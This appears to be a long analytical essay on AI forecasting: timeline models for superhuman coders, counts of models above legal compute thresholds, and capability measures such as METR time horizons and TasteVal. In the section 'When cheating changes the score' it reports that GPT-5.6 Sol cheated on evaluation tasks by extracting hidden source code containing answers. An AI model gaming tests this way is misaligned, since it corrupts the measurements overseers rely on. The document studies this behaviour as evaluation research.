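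The forecasters defend the curve mainly by arguing that growth in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential if a finite amount of progress can produce an AI system better than people at tasks of every length. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so such a system would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. titotal doubts that infinite horizons make sense, and points out that the original write-up expressed uncertainty about whether any system would reach one, since success rates could keep falling as tasks get longer. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The forecasters admit that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they don't expect it.

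Lifland tried to estimate the acceleration from his own coding experience, without first working out what his answers would imply. Comparing tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

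The critique also exposed a programming error. In the model, AI systems already speed up research on algorithms by a factor of about 1.1, and a superhuman coder raises that factor to 8.5. titotal ran the model backwards and found factors below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. The code had interpolated the factor itself, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87.

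Fixing that error moved the median arrival date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing problems found by another critic and making a few smaller improvements brought the total change to more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which reverses the conclusion that one was more likely than not by then. AI Futures Project describes revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and argues that a flawed model combined with judgement is still better than judgement alone. titotal thinks such models deserve little weight in important decisions until they have stronger support from theory or data.

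### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the one described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like the old model, it in effect ties the growth of time horizons to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the previous doubling. The old model's 10% reduction corresponds to a d of 0.9. The new median is 0.92, but d can also be 1, which gives exponential growth, or higher, which gives slower growth.

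With median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old one predicted January 2027 on the accelerating curve. The group attributes about two years of this roughly five-year difference to a smaller speed-up from AI systems before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to research. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about one year, and including compute for experiments adds another. The remaining year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons. The group says that improvements to the model changed its forecast more than new evidence did.

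The value of d still has a large effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found that exponential growth would delay his date for an "automated coder" by five years, to 2034, if he kept his other inputs. An automated coder is the group's term for a system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months from recent data, the date moved back to 2030. The effect of d depends on the doubling time, so an analyst who changes only one of them will misjudge both. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone could move the date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

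Kokotajlo then moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In a later update that year, the group reported only slightly earlier dates, despite changes to the model and its evidence. One of the main remaining differences between the two forecasters is a small one in their medians for the present doubling time, which are 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

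| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 model, median inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Kokotajlo before the first update of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo after that update | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

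The rows in the table use different milestones and inputs, so they don't form a single series. But the first two rows use the same model and the same forecaster's inputs, and correcting mistakes moved the date by 27 months. The original simulation couldn't include the uncertainty from these mistakes, because every draw contained them.

### A simpler model of the same question

METR also tested the forecast with a simpler model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. In this model, the share of AI research that AI systems can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the remaining human work limits the pace. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. METR concludes that the more complex model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

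That date depends most on two parameters, the rate at which ideas get harder to find and the amount of progress needed to automate more tasks. Raising the first to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives a date in 2034. METR says that a date after 2036 would require high values of both. However, the parameter values are educated guesses, and the model took about 15 hours to build and write up. Some of its assumptions, including the approximate path for compute after 2030, come from the AI Futures Model, so the two models' agreement is only partly independent.

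Whether full automation ever happens in these models depends entirely on where the automation curve levels off. In METR's version, the curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so full automation never happens. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, a value METR calls somewhat arbitrary, so it passes 100% at a finite date. If it levelled off at 101%, getting from the middle of the curve to full automation would take about 50% more progress. The choice of upper limit hardly affects a forecast of 99% automation.

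METR's model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. The AI Futures Model has a median of about 0.87, with a plausible range that includes 1. Whitfill and Wu's long-run condition changes at an elasticity of 1, but METR expects little effect on its dates because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period the model covers.

### Letting events happen in a different order

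Changes in specification affect estimates of risk as well as forecasts of dates. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an influential model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI that multiplies the probabilities of six conditions, all of which must hold. The model leaves out when each event happens, so it can't represent a solution that arrives just in time.

A modeller with a background in health economics rebuilt a model of this kind as a race among three events, which were a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI, and an unrelated catastrophe such as nuclear war. The probabilities and dates came from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The new version kept the average probabilities but drew the dates at random from the survey answers. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

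The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution. About a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first. Sampling the dates gives their answers some weight, while comparing only the medians would suggest that the solution always comes too late. Some of the fall in risk comes from draws in which another disaster happens before the AI catastrophe can. The result also depends on treating the solution as a single event that reduces the risk to zero.

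### Reporting more than one specification

Readers can't see any of this when a forecaster publishes only one specification. Psychologists developed a method called multiverse analysis for statistical studies. The analyst runs every reasonable version of the analysis and publishes all the results. titotal did something similar with six curves for time horizons, giving an argument for why each might fit the data. The table shows when each curve reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

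| Curve | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
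| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves now look doubtful. They required an 80% time horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 hours, by mid-2026. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, at the easier success rate of 50%.

The table also shows which choices affect a given conclusion. The claim that a superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2030 holds for three of the curves and fails for two, whichever threshold the analyst uses. The threshold changes the answer only for the gradual acceleration. Someone who wants to test the claim should therefore study the shape of the trend before debating how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

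The main objection to multiverse analysis is that choosing the set of specifications is a judgement. The claim holds in 7 of the 12 cells, but that fraction is not its probability, because titotal endorses none of the curves and doesn't consider them equally likely. Adding a curve on which each doubling takes 15% less time would raise the count to 9 in 14 without adding any evidence. Similarly, five of Whitfill and Wu's six estimates of σ with compute are above 1, but all six use much the same data.

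Forecasters can limit this problem by fixing the list of specifications before they see results, including ones their critics propose, and reporting which choices change the conclusion instead of how many cells support it. They still can't include a specification nobody has thought of, and a long table can make shared assumptions harder to notice. All six of titotal's curves assume that METR's time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress towards a superhuman coder. If a system could reach a very long horizon and still be unable to replace a company's engineers, every date in the table would be too early.

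## Forecasts and counts of models above compute thresholds

Researchers can already count the AI models above a compute threshold, at least roughly, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast date for a superhuman coder. Two groups published forecasts of the model count in 2025. The count also has practical consequences under laws in Europe and the United States.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in October 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
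|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Applies | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Applies | Notification, risk assessment and security duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Applies | Published safety information and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
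| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Export controls on model weights |

None of the EU's thresholds depends on compute alone. At the 10^23 threshold, an AI model counts as general-purpose only if it can also generate language, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The 10^23 figure is recent. The working paper that preceded the final guidelines proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

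The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated the compute (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The provider may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. A forecast of how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP therefore only approximates how many will carry the extra duties. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing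 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

A company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate that figure, and the original model poses a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead. Suppose a company spends 1.5 × 10^25 operations adapting a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. It does not become a provider, because a third of the original compute is 2 × 10^25. If it couldn't find out the original compute, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work would make it a provider.

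### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, starts with the total compute available for AI and works down to individual models.

1. Total compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted mix of two rates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with most of the weight on the slower one.
2. A share of the total goes to training, and the rest goes to other uses such as running finished models.
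3. The largest training run takes a share of the training compute, which fixes the size of the frontier model.
4. The remaining training compute is spread across smaller models, following the pattern in Epoch AI's historical data.
5. The forecasters count the models above each threshold and repeat the whole procedure with other random draws.

A made-up example shows how this produces a count. Suppose developers use 4 × 10^27 operations for training in one year, and the largest run takes a quarter of that, or 10^27. Another 40% goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27 that average 4 × 10^26, which is enough for four models. A further 20% goes to models between 10^25 and 10^26 that average 4 × 10^25, which is enough for twenty, or five times as many models with half the compute. In total, five models are above 10^26 and 25 are above 10^25.

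If every run grows 4.1-fold, any model that would have been above 2.4 × 10^25 is above 10^26, so the count above the fixed threshold rises. The number within a factor of ten of the largest run is still five, because all the runs grew by the same factor. Kumar and Manning's results have the same pattern. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. In their median forecast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far stays at 14 to 16 a year.

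These figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI puts the largest run of early 2025, for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, every model within a factor of ten of it is above 10^26 from 2026. Three years with 14 to 16 such models each would add 42 to 48, which is about the bottom of the forecast range for 10^26. Models further below the largest run account for the rest of the range.

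The middle values of the ranges also suggest that about 45% of the models above the EU's 10^25 threshold in 2028 would still be covered if the threshold were raised to 10^26.

### Which input moves the count

Kumar and Manning also varied the weights on the two growth rates, the share of compute for training and the share for the largest run. The growth weights can change the result most, because growth compounds. Over the five years from 2023 to 2028, growth of 6.3-fold a year produces 22 times as much compute as growth of 3.4-fold. Doubling the training share only doubles the compute, however long the forecast runs. A bigger share for the largest run raises the frontier but leaves less compute for other runs.

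The number of models above a compute threshold changes less than proportionally with the threshold or with the models' training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 above 10^25 FLOP, so the count fell about threefold for each tenfold rise in the threshold. If that pattern holds, multiplying every model's training compute by 22 would multiply the count above a fixed threshold by about 4.6, and doubling it would multiply the count by 1.4.

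Estimates for one company give the growth rate some support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, rose from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is 4.06-fold a year, almost exactly the central rate in the forecast. But OpenAI also uses those chips to run its products for around a billion users, so its training compute may have grown more slowly than the total. A company can also grow partly by taking share from others.

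Other inputs matter more in a rival forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It also projects the size of the largest training run, using hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run, which together grow about 4.6-fold a year in its median scenario. But it extrapolates the number of notable models separately, at 18% growth a year, and then assigns each one a size from the historical distribution, instead of dividing a fixed amount of compute among models.

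In Epoch's forecast, more investment therefore makes models larger but doesn't increase their number, while in Kumar and Manning's it increases the number of models of any given size. This helps explain why Epoch finds the count above 10^26 less sensitive to investment than to the total number of models or the distribution of their sizes. Using the distribution from 2017 instead of the one from 2010 changes the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

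The ranking also changes over time. At first, Epoch's count above 10^26 depends heavily on how many developers train models close to the size of the largest run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because the frontier has moved so far past 10^26 that most models above the threshold are much smaller than the largest run. With a threshold of 10^28, the frontier assumptions would stay important for longer.

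Epoch changed one input at a time for that analysis, but its scenarios change three together. The "conservative" scenario assumes less investment, fewer models and fewer of them near the frontier. It gives 61 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario and 528 in the "aggressive" one. For the start of 2027, the figures are about 10, 30 and 80. Interpolating the median scenario to the end of 2028 gives roughly 140, which is within Kumar and Manning's range but near its upper end. The two forecasts use the same historical dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

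Epoch's median scenario first assumed $300 billion of hardware for the largest run in 2030. Epoch cut the figure to $200 billion because the implied demand for electricity seemed too high. Saltelli and colleagues warn about adjusting inputs until the output looks acceptable, but Epoch took the limit from separate estimates of power supply and reported the change.

They also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds. Using data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. Both tests extrapolated the trend in training compute directly, so they provide little evidence on whether the investment assumptions are sound.

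### The counts so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It lists 22 more that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. Even before any forecasting, the count could therefore be anywhere from 33 to 55, assuming all 33 are classified correctly.

Epoch's *Data on AI Models* shows roughly two announcements a month during 2024. If that pace continued, the count would reach about 117 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's lower figure of 103 would therefore require a slight slowdown, while their upper figure of 306 would require an average of 6.5 new models a month from mid-2025, about three times the 2024 pace.

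The count above 10^26 is harder to judge. Epoch's median forecast was 10 such models by the start of 2026. About six months earlier, its list had only two models with a central estimate that high, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But eight of the 33 models listed have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of them could be above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

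Secrecy causes most of this doubt. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. It had the same difficulty earlier with smaller models. *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found 81 models that were above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that may also have been but lacked confirmed training details.

Counts also depend on how the rules treat training done after the first run. Epoch doesn't count later versions built on the same training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model in its forecast. The EU's one-third rule could make an adapted version a legally separate model, and California adds the compute for later training to a model's total. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning after the first run, the EU and California rules will capture more models than a count of original runs would.

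The Commission could settle part of the question by publishing a list of models with systemic risk. The AI Act requires it to do so and to keep the list up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, as the European Commission's *Article 52* states. The list would draw on companies' own records, but it would still differ from a count of models above 10^25, because a provider may have rebutted the presumption of systemic risk for a model above the threshold and the Commission may have designated one below it.

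### Classifying one model

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and an outside researcher estimates that a model took 1.2 × 10^25 to train, with a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. If the error is normally distributed on a natural-log scale, its standard deviation is ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67. The estimate is ln 1.2 = 0.18 above the threshold on that scale, or 0.27 standard deviations, so the probability that the model is above the threshold is about 0.61.

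To be 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, the researcher would need an estimate of 3 × 10^25. A company that knows its own compute to within the Commission's 30% (also a 90% interval) would need only 1.3 × 10^25, and at 1.2 × 10^25 it would be 87% sure. The law asks the company to classify the model, and the company is far better placed to do so than anyone counting from outside.

Even 0.61 may be too high, because it doesn't account for how common models of different sizes are. Small models outnumber large ones, so an estimate just above the threshold is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model than an underestimate of a larger one. In Epoch's counts, raising the threshold tenfold leaves about a third as many models. Applying that pattern lowers the probability to 0.48, which changes the best guess for this model from above the threshold to below it. The correction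 doesn't apply if the researcher already allowed for how common each size is when setting the interval.

Compute estimates can realistically be wrong by a factor of three. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. Epoch checked this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama-3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24. Of the seven comparisons Epoch lists, these are the only two in which the true figure is just below 10^25, and the method puts both above it.

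A single assumption can also determine whether a model counts as above a threshold. The developers of Inflection-2.5 said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. But Epoch includes Inflection-2.5 in its list of models above the threshold because it outperforms Inflection-2, which its developers say used 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch assumes that the better model used at least as much.

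### What the errors do to a count

Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. Even if each estimate is accurate to within 30%, all six could be below the threshold.

The best estimate of how many models exceed a threshold is the sum of their probabilities of exceeding it. For twenty models like the one above, each with a probability of 0.61, the expected count is about 12, whereas counting every model whose central estimate exceeds the threshold would give 20. If the errors are independent, the true number is between about 9 and 16 in 90% of cases. If all the estimates share one error, the true number could be anything from 0 to 20. Shared errors are likely here because several estimates on Epoch's list depend on its figure for GPT-4, and many others depend on the same relationship between test scores and compute.

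Some models below the threshold will also have estimates above it. If 100 models are really above 10^25, sizes follow the same pattern as before, and every estimate has an independent error of a factor of three, then about 106 models would have estimates above the threshold. About 17 of those would really be below it, and the count would miss about 11 of the 100 models that are above it.

The total is therefore much more reliable than the list. An error of 6% is small compared with a forecast range of 103 to 306, so Kumar and Manning's conclusions about the size of a regulator's workload don't depend on classifying each model correctly. The total doesn't help a particular company, however, because its duties depend on its own model, and mistakes about other companies' models don't cancel out a mistake about that one.

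### Fixed lines and lines that follow the frontier

Developers can plan for a fixed threshold, because a company can work out before training whether its model will exceed 10^25 operations without knowing anything about its competitors. A fixed threshold also continues to cover models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. Epoch cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match an older one trained with between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27. If the concern is capability, this is a reason not to raise the threshold, and perhaps to lower it.

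The main argument for setting a threshold relative to the frontier is that it limits regulators' workload. Epoch concludes that a fixed threshold would force regulators either to expand or to keep raising it. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold about every 20 months to keep pace with the largest training run. A rule that covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would adjust automatically. The forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year under such a rule suggests that a regulator could assess each one closely.

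A rule that moves with the frontier also fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. As Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* shows, that definition rises with the frontier, while the threshold for presuming that a model meets it stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP. As the frontier moves further beyond this threshold, more models will exceed it without meeting the definition, and more providers will have grounds to contest the presumption.

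But a relative line depends entirely on the largest run. On Epoch's list, 25 models have a numerical estimate. A line at a tenth of Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cover six of them. Without Grok-3, the largest run would be Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the line would cover 18. xAI's decision to train Grok-3 would therefore remove 13 other models from the rule, 12 of them its competitors', even though those models hadn't changed. An error in the estimate for the largest run would also move the line, shifting every model's margin in the same direction. Regulators could limit these effects by basing the line on an average, such as that of the five largest runs, or by continuing to cover any model that was once above the line. Under the second option, the number of covered models would keep growing.

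The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on what the law is meant to limit. If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, a model that reaches it remains just as dangerous after someone trains a larger one, yet a relative threshold would stop covering it. If the danger comes mainly from capabilities nobody has examined, regulators should focus on frontier models.

### When more compute doesn't mean more capability

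Both kinds of threshold rely on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and the evidence for that has weakened. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 could be below California's threshold while older, weaker models are above it, although the compute for GPT-5's later training might put it over.

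xAI's Grok 4 is an example in the other direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that its developers pretrained it on more data than any model before it, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. Those companies had spent much of their compute on experiments to find better ways of training before committing to a very large run.

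Compute is still useful as a first filter, because a model trained with 10^23 operations is very unlikely to rival one trained with 10^26. The problem arises only between models whose training compute differs by perhaps a factor of ten or less, where a better training method can outweigh the difference in compute. Most disputes about a threshold involve models in this range.

The weaker link between compute and performance also makes the counts less reliable, since Epoch infers the training compute of many models from their test scores. This method works only if models with similar scores used similar amounts of training compute. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering, and chose not to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high.

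Forecasts of the count can also be wrong even if total compute grows at exactly the forecast rate. If companies move compute from large training runs to experiments, the share for training falls and fewer models cross each threshold. If they instead train several medium-sized models in place of one very large one, the largest run's share of training compute falls, and more models may cross 10^25 while fewer cross 10^27.

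## Measurements and expert forecasts of capability thresholds

Capability thresholds don't rely on training compute, but capability has no natural unit. Whether a model has passed a threshold can depend on how evaluators score a test, how much proof a rule requires, or how a survey question is worded.

### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

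P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^s)

T is the length of the task, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when T equals H. The 80% horizon is H · 4^(−1/s), so it depends on both H and s.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 2.4 hours. It passes an eight-hour threshold at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. Its 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

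GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

The choice of success rate can affect the trend in time horizons as well as their level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success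 falls less steeply with task length in October than in March. Two points are too few to determine a curve reliably, and the 80% values are far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam could find slow growth at 80% success in a period when agents improved considerably on longer tasks.

### When cheating changes the score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

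- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule (95% interval of 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The rate of cheating may also depend on how the prompt is worded, so rewording it could change a model's score under the standard rule.

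| Is the 50% horizon above… | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating left out | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours? | Yes, across the interval | Yes, across the interval | Yes |
| 8 hours? | Yes, but the interval includes 8 | Yes, across the interval | Yes |
| 16 hours? | No, but the interval includes 16 | Yes, but the interval includes 16 | Yes |
| 167 hours (a month of work)? | No, across the interval | No, but the interval includes 167 | Yes |

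Only the claim about four hours holds in every version, even when the intervals are taken into account. The answer for a month of work depends on the scoring rule, and running the same tasks more times would not settle it.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

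### Levels are less certain than trends

Other choices in the analysis have smaller effects. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme values. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Lowering the later points more than the earlier ones also slows the trend slightly. For example, if the last point of a two-year trend drops by 20% and the first stays the same, the doubling time rises from 131 days to 139.

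METR's method treats each human completion time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and for human attempts that failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

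The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the crossing date but not the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

The next table converts these choices into time, using METR's doubling time of 131 days for the trend since 2023.

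| Change in the analysis | Effect on the horizon | Shift in a crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected regularisation | Up to 20% lower | Up to 6 weeks later |
| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher | 7–10 weeks earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | Factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| 80% success instead of 50% (if a fifth as long) | Factor of 5 lower | 10 months later |
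| Sol's cheating left out | Factor of 6.3 higher | 11 months earlier |
| Sol's cheating counted as success | At least a factor of 24 higher | At least 20 months earlier |

The last two rows apply to a forecast only if later models cheat about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Combining the low end of Sol's standard interval with the largest error in human times gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The claim that the model passes two hours therefore holds under every change in the table except the stricter success rate.

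In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. After METR changed its tasks again, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one of the open-ended tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

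### A break in the growth rate of research skill

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend partly on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill on eight AI research tasks. The model under test describes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them using up to 40 hours of time on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

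The main result is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also have central values above 1, but their intervals start at about 0.75, so the data don't show that they have passed the experts.

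The baseline uses the best person's result on each task, which gives the experts an advantage that isn't visible in the threshold. The experts also cost about $9,100 per attempt, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. But the tasks give quick and clear feedback, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people who also lacked it. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant.

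The frontier multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). To test whether this break in the trend was real, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times under each of several changes to the analysis. The break was statistically significant in at least 91% of draws under every change except dropping the two newest models, where it was significant in 82%. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months under all the changes.

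Those percentages describe how often the break appears in resampled data, not the probability that research skill will keep doubling every three months. They also depend on the choice of measure. Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how much compute the model used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break.

Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the compute, but its final results are only 1.14 times as good as theirs. Both findings can be true if results improve slowly near the end of a run, because a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may then have reached the expert's final score much earlier. A forecaster who expects compute to be the bottleneck should care more about the compute multiplier, while one who is waiting for results that people couldn't get at all should look at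 final quality. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was entirely new to the literature.

They also used their estimate in two existing forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone sustains an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, that it also applies to research on thousands of chips, and that unmeasured skills, such as choosing which problems to study, improve equally fast.

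The size of this change also depends on how quickly research taste improves with general capability, which is uncertain. The model's inputs imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate one doubling every 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. If a doubling took 8.8 points, taste would improve more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed, and the share of simulations with an explosion should fall instead of rising.

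The other forecast is Jaffe and Sherburn's extension of the network of feedback loops by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself when an exponent for the returns to better researchers is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. If a third of research spending still goes to people, only values in the upper half of that range are high enough to sustain progress, and no value in the range is high enough once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

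### What slower compute growth would do

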